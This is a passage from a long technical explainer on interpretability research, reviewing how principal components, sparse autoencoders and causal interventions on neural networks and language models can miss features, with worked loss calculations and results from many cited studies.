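The training method also affects which feature explains more variance. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and Adam is a common algorithm for updating a network's weights. With Adam and a moderate amount of dropout, the small network developed a slight bias towards the hard feature, but only at the very end of training. The easy feature still explained more variance when accuracy on the hard feature had reached 90% to 95%. Transformers trained on the letter strings showed no such reversal. Lampinen and colleagues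 expect large models to behave like the small network before the end of its training, because developers do not usually train large models to full convergence, but they did not test this at scale.

These exceptions show that networks do not always represent simple features most strongly. The size of the effect also varies, and in some of the image tasks it had nearly disappeared by the last hidden layer. When a network represents the more complex feature most strongly, a method that ranks features by variance can still miss a simpler one that the network uses. In a ResNet that represents shape most strongly, for example, the method is more likely to overlook colour.

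The differences in variance were systematic in the limited sense that they came from factors such as complexity, frequency and position, and persisted across random starting weights. But their direction depends on the architecture, the data and the training method. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that it would be exceedingly difficult to predict the bias in a system that performs many tasks on rich inputs. Researchers therefore cannot correct for it by assuming that the features they missed are complex.

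### Complex features in a trained image classifier

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), Fel, Béthune and colleagues studied a more realistic network, a ResNet50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They extracted 10,000 candidate features from its second-to-last layer, about five times as many as the layer has units. They scored a feature as complex if linear probes could read it only from the later layers. By this measure, features for sky, grass and watermarks were simple, while those for ears, whiskers and insect legs were complex.

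The complex features tended to appear later in training. By the end, they were also individually less important, as measured by the average size of each feature's contribution to a class score. However, removing the most complex features step by step noticeably reduced the network's accuracy. Fel and colleagues call them "support features" because each contributes little, but together they contribute a lot.

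This agrees with the small experiments on the order of learning but does not test their main result. Nobody fixed the importance of the ImageNet features in advance, so the complex ones may explain less simply because the network relies on them less. Another difficulty is that the complexity score depends on how much a feature varies. For each layer, the formula multiplies a probe's accuracy by the feature's variance, and a low average product means high complexity, so a feature that varies little scores as complex whatever it responds to. Its measured importance will also tend to be low, because importance depends on the size of the feature's values. Fel and colleagues expect variances of around 1 or less, but any well below 1 would by themselves create part of the observed relationship between complexity and importance.

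The list of 10,000 may also be incomplete, because it comes from a method designed to rebuild the activations with as little squared error as possible. Activations rebuilt from the list led to the same prediction as the originals in over 99% of cases, so whatever the list omits must have little effect on the network's top predicted class, at least on ordinary photographs.

### Recurrent networks

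A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step, feeding its activations from each step into the next. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2023) showed that two such networks can perform the same task even when one takes its output from strong directions in its activations and the other from weak ones. Both networks had to move a point around a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a signal. The only deliberate difference between them was the size of their output weights before training.

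At every moment, the size of an output is a product of three quantities:

output = (size of the output weights) × (size of the activity) × (correlation between them)

The task determines the output, and the activity must stay fairly large for the network to be stable. If the output weights are large, their correlation with the activity must therefore be small, so the output comes from directions in which the activity varies little.

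In the network with small output weights, the first two principal components reconstructed the output almost perfectly, with an *R*² (the share of the output's variance explained) of 0.99. In the network with large output weights, the first two gave an *R*² of 0.005, and a good reconstruction took eight. Yet the total activity was about equally simple in both networks, with four components holding 90% of the variance in the first and five in the second. The second network's leading components were also misleading, because they rotated in the same direction whether the output went clockwise or anticlockwise.

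Schuessler and colleagues found the same contrast on five tasks. Both kinds of network performed the same task, so the complexity of the feature cannot explain the difference. But they attribute the difference to the need for stable feedback and say that it does not arise in networks without recurrence.

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, went further and intervened on individual components. Their network controls an agent that moves along a 200-unit track and earns a reward by stopping in a 10-unit zone. At each step the agent chooses to stop or go, and if it goes, its speed is random. In half the trials a cue signals that the agent is in the zone, and in the others the agent has to work out its position by adding up its speeds.

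The first two principal components encode position, and interventions confirm that the agent uses them. When Hawes and Nolan held both components at their values for a position far from the reward, the agent never stopped. When they held them at their values for a position at or just before the reward zone, it stopped all along the track. A researcher could reasonably conclude that the agent tracks its position with these two components and stops when they reach the right values.

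That explanation leaves out a lot. The sixth component accounts for only 4.1% of the variance, but holding it at its average value reduced performance in trials without a cue by 93%. The activity stayed in its usual region and the units stayed within their normal range, so the drop did not come from pushing the network into an abnormal state. Hawes and Nolan got similar results when they repeated the component tests on 92 successfully trained models.

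Four components were enough for the agent to track position, though its performance suffered. It needed 15 to earn the reward in more than 99% of trials at the speeds used in training. When Hawes and Nolan halved or doubled the speeds, it needed more than 35. The third component seemed to matter only at these unfamiliar speeds, so tests at familiar speeds would have made it look unnecessary.

The connections between units suggest why weak signals matter so much here. Hawes and Nolan split the matrix of recurrent weights into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. The two strongest patterns maintain the estimate of position. After an unexpected change in speed, this estimate is slightly wrong, and many weaker patterns together correct it on the next step. With only the five strongest patterns, the agent earned over 75% of the rewards at familiar speeds, but it needed at least 224 patterns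 to earn more than 99%. In a second task, where the agent had to navigate a maze, the weaker patterns again corrected errors in the estimate of position.

Feedback probably makes these recurrent networks unusually sensitive to the loss of a weak signal, because an uncorrected error carries over into every later step. A network that processes each input once has less opportunity to accumulate errors this way. But transformers can also behave differently under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Friedman and colleagues, who simplified a transformer by keeping only the top principal components of the vectors its attention heads use to choose between tokens. The simplified model was accurate on familiar data but failed on more challenging test sets. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the harder cases may depend on complex features with too little variance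 to be kept.

### Large language models

Researchers cannot repeat the controlled experiments on large language models, because nobody has a complete list of the features in one. They can test whether a model needs its low-variance directions, or measure the variance of a direction they already know.

The most dramatic result is still Salfati's experiment, in which GPT-2 small broke down when its middle blocks kept only eight dimensions, which held about 95% of the variance. Even with 64 dimensions and about 99% of the variance, perplexity was 524, compared with 47 for the intact model. Salfati, the sole author, works for a company, fraQtl AI Research. The paper is about compressing models, not interpreting them, and the perplexities come from only 16 held-out samples of Wikipedia text.

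A larger problem is that most of the variance may come from massive activations, which are extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions at a few token positions. These values draw attention to those tokens and can be almost independent of the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a single direction holds about 97% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2. The share is the same in Llama-3.1-8B, but it fell to 3% when the researchers left out the first position in each text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it stayed above 99% even without that position. If GPT-2 resembles Llama in this respect, most of what Salfati's procedure preserved was the difference between the first token and all the others.

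If one direction holds 97% of the variance, all the others together hold 3%. An approximation that keeps 99% of the total may then lose a third of that 3%, and one that keeps 95% may lose nearly all of it. Losses that large would explain why the model breaks down.

The confound does not explain the whole rise in perplexity. With 256 dimensions, Salfati kept about 99.9% of the variance. By the same calculation, this loses only about 3% of the variance outside the dominant direction, yet perplexity still tripled, to 145. The two papers processed their data differently, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that GPT-2 depends on some weak directions. A fairer test would keep the dominant direction in every run and count only the variance outside it.

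Massive activations are also an extreme example of how a direction can have high variance but carry little information about the text. They have a function in the model, but a researcher who studied the strongest direction in GPT-2 would learn almost nothing about how the model handles a particular sentence.

Other measurements concern directions that researchers found using labels. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports how much variance lies along the direction that a probe uses to tell true statements from false ones. At layer 25, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across eight tasks and was about 1% or less in four of them. In those four tasks, the direction with the most variance at right angles to the probe's held between 28% and 43%. PCA could therefore reveal the truth direction in some tasks but easily miss it in others. However, although a probe can read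 truth from this direction, the model may not use it to produce its answers.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of the leading components. It tests Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on sequences from a process with hidden states. To predict such a sequence well, a model needs to estimate how likely each hidden state is. Linear probes recovered most of the information about these probabilities from the top 64 to 128 principal components, and adding more helped little. A plot of only two or three components would still miss much of this information. Harder problems required more components, which fits the pattern in the small networks.

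The principal component with the most variance may affect the style of a model's answers more than their content. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) removed this component at layers where a model's representations change sharply. The model dropped its usual response format and answered directly, but the content of its answers mostly stayed the same. The second and third components mattered more for drawing conclusions from a chain of reasoning. High variance was therefore a poor guide to which of these components carried the content, although all three had some effect on the response.

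There is also evidence that variance and influence are linked. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how much a language model's layers amplify or shrink small changes in the activations, using about 1,000 directions per layer. In the middle layers, random directions and directions for particular words had low variance, and changes along them shrank more than changes along directions for broader concepts. If this holds widely, a search that favours high variance at least favours directions along which changes tend to persist.

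However, a random direction is unlikely to match any feature that the model uses, so changes along it would probably fade. The link describes an average over many directions, so individual features could still have little variance and a large effect. The hard feature in the 2024 experiments was one of these, because a smaller push was needed along its direction than along the easy feature's to reverse the network's answer.

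## What sparse autoencoders leave out

PCA finds at most as many directions as a layer has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find far more because its dictionary can be larger than that. But researchers train SAEs to rebuild activations, so an SAE can still easily miss a feature that adds little to them.

### How a layer can hold more features than dimensions

Superposition is possible when few features are active at once. In the simplest case, two features share one dimension. Suppose that *f*₁ and *f*₂ are zero on most inputs and positive on the rest, and that the layer stores only

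*h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂

When only one feature is active, the sign of *h* shows which one it is and the size of *h* shows how strong it is. A later layer can recover *f*₁ by replacing negative values of *h* with zero, and *f*₂ by doing the same to −*h*. This fails only when both features are active, which happens less often the rarer they are. A linear probe does much worse, explaining only half of each feature's variance if the features are independent and have equal variance.

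In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, measuring activity along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore uses the term superposition only if a single decoder of a stated kind can still recover each feature to within a stated tolerance. If the decoder exploits sparsity, the width a layer needs is roughly proportional to the number of features active at once, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the total number of features can be much larger than the width.

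### How researchers train a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *h* into a long list of strengths *z*, and a decoder, which adds up dictionary directions *d* in those strengths:

*z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + … + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, *b* and *c* are constant offsets, and each direction has length 1. Training adjusts all of these numbers on a large sample of activations to

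minimise the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many entries at once. Without it, the SAE could rebuild the activations from almost any large set of directions. TopK SAEs, a common variant, have no penalty and instead keep only the *k* largest strengths for each activation. After training, researchers work out what each entry stands for from the texts that activate it.

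### What a dictionary entry is worth

Consider an isolated feature, whose direction is at right angles to everything else in the layer. It is active with probability *p*, always with magnitude *m*. If the dictionary has no entry for it, each occurrence adds *m*² to the loss. If there is an entry and the encoder gives it strength *z*, each occurrence costs

(*m* − *z*)² + *λz*

When *m* exceeds *λ*/2, this cost is lowest at *z* = *m* − *λ*/2, where it equals *λm* − *λ*²/4. The entry therefore saves *m*² − *λm* + *λ*²/4 per occurrence, which is (*m* − *λ*/2)², and lowers the average loss by

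*p*(*m* − *λ*/2)²

When *m* is *λ*/2 or less, the best strength is zero and the entry is worth nothing.

With *λ* = 0.2, representing a common feature with *p* = 0.1 and *m* = 2 reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × 1.9² = 0.361. Representing a rare feature with *p* = 0.001 and *m* = 1 reduces it by 0.001 × 0.9² = 0.00081, or about 450 times less. These reductions are close to the variances of the two features, which are 0.36 and 0.001. An SAE therefore prioritises features in a similar order to PCA, at least when the features are isolated, but it can represent many more of them before it runs out of dictionary entries.

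The SAE objective, like PCA's, does not include a feature's effect on the network's output. An SAE with room for only one feature would learn a common feature rather than a rare one, even if the network's answer depended entirely on the rare one.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) derives a similar formula for features of magnitude 1. It assumes that an SAE reconstructs such a feature perfectly with a fixed penalty of *λ*, so an entry reduces the expected loss by *p*(1 − *λ*). The best use of *N* entries is then to cover the *N* most frequent features.

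### Which known concepts have an entry

The AI company Anthropic tested this kind of prediction on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model released in March 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. They then chose families of familiar concepts and checked which ones had an entry:

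1. They gave the model a short text that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman".
2. They took the five entries most active on the last token and had the model write an explanation of each.
3. A human rater judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the entry responds to.

The model could list every London borough when asked, but even the largest SAE had entries for only about 60% of them. The model evidently has the information somewhere, but its middle layer may not have a separate direction for each borough. The check for entries could also miss one that was only the sixth most active.

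Whether a concept had an entry depended largely on how often it occurred in text. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of an entry when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of entries in use. In the largest SAE, about 65% of entries never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. A concept therefore had an even chance of an entry in that SAE if it occurred slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion entries in use for an even chance.

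This fits the formula if features have similar magnitudes, because *p* then determines which ones get an entry. It is unclear whether frequency in the SAE's training text or in the model's matters, since the two were very similar. Templeton and colleagues also point out that a concept without its own entry may still be present in the rebuilt activations. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A search for a single entry would miss the concept, even though the SAE had kept the information.

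### What a larger dictionary adds

Comparing SAEs of different sizes can reveal omissions without a list of known concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 dictionary entries. They classed an entry in a larger SAE as new if its cosine similarity to every entry in a smaller one was below 0.7. They chose this threshold because adding an entry below it to the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, while adding one above it usually made it worse by representing the same information twice.

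Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) were new compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest entries in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the new entries to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the new entries account for roughly half of the difference. Most of the rest presumably comes from finer versions of entries that the smaller SAE already had.

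Some of the extra entries in a large dictionary are combinations of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can describe every coloured shape with six entries, two of them active at a time. A larger one can have an entry for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and activate only one, which reduces the penalty for active entries. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-entry dictionary. It described the entry for Einstein using more general entries for science, famous people and Germany, among others. With 2,304 entries, the second SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions. So we can't count a network's features by counting the entries in a dictionary.

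Later work gives more reason for optimism about what larger dictionaries find. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is a sparse sum of features from one fixed set. It proves that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries then recover more of that set, starting with the most common features. The paper tests this on two models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry SAEs had a match in every larger SAE.

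This result is compatible with the 43%, because a dictionary can keep most of its entries as it grows and still be far from complete. Leask and colleagues measured how much of a larger dictionary was missing from a smaller one, while Peng and colleagues measured how much of a smaller dictionary remained in larger ones. The proof also concerns how often features occur in the data, so it does not guarantee that an SAE finds a rare feature with a large effect on the output.

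### Differences between random seeds

The entries an SAE learns also depend on the random numbers its training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched each entry with a partner in the other SAE and counted the pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 30% of their 131,000 entries on the language model Llama 3 8B and 42% of their 32,768 entries on Pythia-160M.

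Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. These entries tended to be active less often and were harder to explain, but some had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore missed some interpretable candidate features that another run found.

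How much SAEs overlap depends on the kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than between TopK SAEs, and Leask and colleagues, who used a penalty, matched 94% of entries between SAEs of the same size. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) has since examined what the unshared entries do. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. An entry from one SAE reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. Most entries recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller, unstable group recurred in almost none. The unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

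Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two groups' effects by removing entries from the reconstruction and putting the result back into the model. Removing unstable entries raised the next-word loss much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable entries to allow for their lower activity. This is reassuring about average performance but is weaker evidence about rare behaviours, because an entry that matters on a handful of prompts barely changes an average over ordinary text.

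The unstable directions from different runs also lay in much the same part of the activation space. Two SAEs can cover the same plane with different pairs of axes, so a direction in one SAE without a match in the other is not necessarily a feature that the other missed. But a researcher who intervenes on one direction at a time will still test different candidates in each run.

Training many SAEs to find the unstable entries takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim and Dasari, 2026) shows that statistics from a single TopK run predict much of the result. The best single predictor is crowding. Entries with many similar directions nearby are more likely to recur than isolated ones.

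### What the reconstruction error contains

An SAE leaves an error on every activation, the difference between *h* and *ĥ*. Some methods for tracing a computation include this difference as separate "error nodes". Missing features are only one source of this error. In the example with the common and the rare feature, suppose the dictionary has an entry only for the common one. The penalty makes the SAE rebuild that feature at 1.9 instead of 2, which adds 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 to the average squared error. Missing the rare feature adds the same amount, 0.001 × 1² = 0.001. The total error is only 0.5% of the average squared size of the activations, even though the SAE has missed one of the two features.

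Engels, Smith and Tegmark tried to separate the sources of SAE error in three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation. If an SAE lacks an entry for a feature, the error should contain that feature's contribution, and a linear map should be able to recover it. They called the part that the map predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

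The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The part it explained is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, when the dictionary grew but the number of active entries stayed fixed, the linear error shrank while the nonlinear error stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues therefore split the unexplained variance into three parts: error from absent features, which larger SAEs would remove if the trend continued; linear error that would remain even then; and nonlinear error.

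Two further tests suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear error. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and the first SAE's entries were somewhat harder to interpret. The differences are small, and the division into three parts relies on extrapolation. In some other layers, the nonlinear error shrank slightly as dictionaries grew.

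Adding either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the rebuilt activations restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The nonlinear error may therefore carry information the model uses, even if no list of single directions would capture it. Larger dictionaries also made most of their errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

### Why measures of the remainder differ

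Researchers often summarise what an SAE leaves out in a single percentage, but these percentages measure different things. One is the share of variance that the SAE fails to explain. Another compares the model's next-word loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction of a layer's activations with its loss when researchers ablate those activations. The squared error fell by 58% from Leask and colleagues' smallest SAE to their largest. The share of the loss recovered rose from 91.5% to 98.0% when the activations were ablated to zero, and from 87.6% to 97.0% when they were ablated to their average. The smallest SAE therefore fails to recover 8.5% or 12.4% of the loss, depending only on the type of ablation.

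None of these numbers measures the share of features that the SAE has missed. Variance explained mostly reflects strong and frequent features, and next-word loss mostly reflects features that often affect predictions in ordinary text. A concept check like Anthropic's counts each concept once, however common it is, but covers only concepts that someone thought to include.

Choosing the SAE with the lower reconstruction error can mean choosing a worse list of features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. They compared an SAE built with exactly the 50 correct directions to one they had trained, allowing each an average of only five active entries. The correct SAE had a squared error of 4.88, and the trained one had 2.73. The trained SAE's error was lower because it mixed features that tend to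 occur together, so one entry could represent several.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recovered the true features in artificial data when training allowed the correct number of active entries. They also developed a way to estimate that number and concluded that most SAEs in common use allow too few. In their main experiments, the artificial features were all at right angles to each other, which makes the problem easier than in a real model.

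A high interpretability score also does not show that an SAE has found every feature that causes a model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Features that disappear into other entries

An SAE can also have an entry for a feature but fail to activate it on some inputs where the feature is present, which is called feature absorption. Suppose one direction means "begins with L" and another means "lion", each with magnitude 1. With *λ* = 0.2, separate entries give a loss of 0.38 each time the word "lion" appears. The SAE can reduce this loss to 0.27 by pointing its "lion" entry halfway between the two directions and leaving the "begins with L" entry inactive. Since "lion" always begins with L, the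 merged entry loses no information.

A researcher might see a feature that seems to detect words beginning with L but does not activate on "lion". Ablating this feature would not change how the model handles "lion", even if the model was using the word's first letter. The list of features looks complete, but it has gaps on particular inputs.

Peng and colleagues measured such gaps for inputs beginning with "a". In an SAE with 512 entries, a single entry was active on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". In an SAE with 2,048 entries, the most general "a" entry was active on 24% of the "ab" inputs and 34% of the "ap" inputs, because separate "ab" and "ap" entries were active on the rest instead. In still larger SAEs, the general entry's coverage recovered. The loss also disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active entries as the largest, so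 absorption may often result from limiting the number of active entries too strictly. This evidence comes from a few hierarchies whose features the researchers already knew.

Curved features, which vary along more than one dimension, cause a different problem. In GPT-2, for instance, the days of the week form a circle. No single direction can represent a circle, but an SAE can approximate it with many entries that each cover a short arc, and each extra entry improves the approximation slightly. If the circle is present in 10% of activations, an extra entry that reduces the loss by only 0.0081 per occurrence lowers the average loss as much as an entry for the rare feature in the earlier example.

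Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million entries in which the most common feature was curved and all the others were simple. When the loss on the curved feature fell slowly enough with each added entry, that feature took up almost all of them, and the SAE found only 3 million features. They do not know whether this happens in practice. When they trained SAEs on artificial circles and spheres, adding entries kept improving the results, but the improvement soon stopped if the points also varied in distance from the centre. If real curved features vary in the same way, they may take up few entries.

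### Attempts to find rarer features

Since an entry's value is proportional to *p*, one remedy is to train on data in which the rare features are common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used a small sample of physics texts to retrieve 13.9 million similar tokens from a large web corpus. They then continued training a general SAE for the language model Gemma-2b on those tokens. The resulting SAE had entries linked to more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE that had continued training on the whole corpus.

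They also changed the loss to give more weight to the worst-rebuilt examples:

(1/*t*) × log(average of exp(*t* × loss))

When *t* is near zero, the loss is the ordinary average over examples. When *t* is large, the examples with the highest loss dominate. A missing feature then raises the loss more, even if it is rare, because it leaves a large error where it occurs. Muhamed and colleagues report that this weighting improved detection of rare concepts but somewhat reduced control over individual ones.

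A separate test used specialised SAEs to remove gender information from a classifier that predicts people's professions. The classifier's accuracy on the group it had handled worst rose by 12.5%. Specialised SAEs therefore probably find a larger share of the features within their subject, although nobody had a full list of those features to check against. To use them, researchers have to know in advance which subject is important. The dictionary also stayed the same size, so the new entries may have displaced others.

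*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes another approach, which trains SAEs to keep the network's output the same when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. This adds the term missing from the entry-value formula. A feature that doesn't affect later layers is no longer worth an entry, but a faint feature with a large effect can be. The entries should therefore include fewer features that the network doesn't use.

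The gain in recall is less certain. If a feature occurs with probability *p* and losing it raises the output loss by *c* each time, its dictionary entry lowers the average loss by roughly *pc* before any penalty, so rare features remain at a disadvantage. The training runs gave consistent results with two random seeds, but both could have missed the same features.

Combining training runs can make SAEs more stable without helping them find more of a model's features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries of several SAEs and built new SAEs from the entries most likely to recur. The new SAEs were more stable and reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. But this procedure drops the least stable entries, which tend to be the rarest.

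### How many features remain unfound

No one has published a reliable estimate of how many features sparse autoencoders leave out. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and said they had no estimate of the total. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model. They were also unsure whether "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem.

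Estimating how many features sparse autoencoders miss would require knowing how quickly feature frequency falls from the most common features to the rarest. The concept check gives part of that curve for elements, cities, animals and foods, but people already have names for these categories. In 2025, Michaud and colleagues wrote that they still did not know the true distribution of feature frequencies. Even Peng and colleagues, whose theory assumes a fixed set of features, describe the size of that set as unknown and likely very large.

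## What intervening on a discovered feature establishes

By intervening on each feature that a discovery method proposes, researchers can check which ones affect the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues argue that this check cannot show that the list is complete. In steps, their argument is:

1. Researchers generally intervene on features they have already found with a method such as regression, PCA or clustering.
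2. These methods favour some features over others that matter just as much to the network's behaviour.
3. An intervention tests only the feature it alters.
4. Therefore, even if every tested feature proves to be causal, other causal features may remain untested.

The third step is implicit in the original, but the conclusion depends on it. Lampinen and colleagues accept that a successful intervention strengthens the case for the feature it targets, but they worry about the features that nobody targeted.

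Experiments on small networks and the behaviour of sparse autoencoders strongly support the claim that discovery methods favour some features. The argument would hold even without this bias, since a method that missed features at random would also leave some untested. Bias makes the omissions harder to correct, because a second method with the same bias will tend to miss the same features.

### Intervening on every component

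Researchers can sometimes do without a discovery method and intervene on each of a network's components in turn. This takes little compute for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. But Sharkey and colleagues note that each intervention typically needs its own run of the model. A full sweep can therefore take too much compute for large models, long texts or small units such as the entries of a sparse autoencoder. A model with 100 layers and 100 heads per layer, reading 10,000 tokens, has 100 million combinations of head and token to test on a single text.

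A cheaper option is to estimate the effect of each patch from gradients:

estimated effect = (gradient of *M* with respect to the activation) × (new value − old value)

One calculation of the gradients is then enough to estimate the effect of changing each component. Sharkey and colleagues report that such estimates work well in practice, but they rely on a linear approximation of the network between the old and new values, which is sometimes poor. Like other gradient methods, this one can miss a feature that affects the output only through its sign.

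A sweep is also exhaustive only for the units it covers. Suppose a head raises the score by 2 through one feature and lowers it by 2 through another. Ablating the whole head leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher would wrongly dismiss both features.

Testing components one at a time can also understate a mechanism that is spread over several of them. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares two versions of a task in a language model. In one, ablating a single attention connection removed 94% of the effect under study. In the other, ablating any single component removed at most 24%, but ablating a route of four connections removed 68.7%.

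### What ablation, patching and steering measure

The three main interventions answer different questions. Suppose that a network answers "yes" when the score

*M* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃

is positive, and "no" otherwise. Each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, so the network is taking a majority vote.

Ablation estimates how much a feature contributes compared with a baseline. Setting *f*₁ to its average of zero changes *M* by 1. The result depends on the baseline, and therefore on the inputs used to compute it. If *f*₁ were +1 on every prompt in the test set, its average would be +1. Setting it to that average would then have no effect, while setting it to zero would lower *M* by 1.

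Patching estimates how much a feature contributes to the difference between two inputs. Replacing *f*₁ with its value from another input changes *M* by 2 if the values differ and leaves *M* unchanged if they are the same. Patching therefore cannot detect a feature that the two inputs share. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching between "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". Patching here can show what makes the answer Rome instead of Paris, but not what makes it a city.

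Steering estimates how much the output changes when a feature changes by a chosen amount. Adding 6 to *f*₁ raises *M* by 6. This would be true even if *f*₁ never varied on real inputs, so a strong response to steering does not show that the feature helps explain the network's normal behaviour.

### How a strong intervention hides other features

In the voting example, changing *f*₁ from −1 to +1, which keeps it within its normal range, changes the answer only when *f*₂ and *f*₃ disagree, which happens on half of all inputs. Adding 6 to *f*₁ makes *M* at least 3 whatever the other features are, so the answer is always "yes". Subtracting 6 makes it always "no". Someone who saw only the results of adding and subtracting 6 could wrongly conclude that *f*₁ controls the answer completely and that there are no other features to find.

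Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong intervention can overwhelm the contribution of other features and lead researchers to believe they have found the only mechanism. They connect this with causal preemption, in which one cause produces an effect and suppresses a backup cause. The danger was smaller in the 2024 steering check, where each feature had its own output.

Some published interventions multiply feature values by up to 15, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) measured how much the strength of an intervention matters for an SAE entry that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The entry tends to be active when a question is about a person, film or other entity unfamiliar to the model. When Che and Li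 repeated the published steering, the model declined to answer 79% of such questions, up from 33%.

They then set the entry to a fixed value at a single token. A value near the top of its normal range raised the share of declined questions by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The published steering reaches a much higher value, above any the entry showed on unedited questions, and setting the entry to that value raised the share by 12 points. The published steering itself had a still larger effect, probably because it also covered the later tokens of the prompt.

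Che and Li also copied the entry's normal values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Copying the value from an unknown entity into a question about a known one reproduced 12% of the natural difference in how often the model declined. Copying in the other direction removed 7%. Neither result was clearly different from zero. The method can detect larger effects, since both figures were about 95% for 147 SAE features that handle subject–verb agreement in a very small model.

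A shortfall like the missing 88% shows that something outside the tested feature produces most of the behaviour, so interventions can reveal that a list of features is incomplete. Lampinen and colleagues recommend characterising a system's behaviour as completely as possible, and in varied settings that may engage different mechanisms. The more of the behaviour researchers have measured, the more easily they can notice that the listed features do not account for it.

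However, a list of features can be incomplete even when there is no shortfall. Che and Li found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates known from unknown entities. Copying its value from questions about unknown entities into questions about known ones reproduced 89% of the difference between them, so the direction is nearly sufficient to make the model decline. But the reverse copy removed only 7% of the difference. The model can evidently decline without the direction's usual value at that token, so other tokens or components must be able to produce the behaviour.

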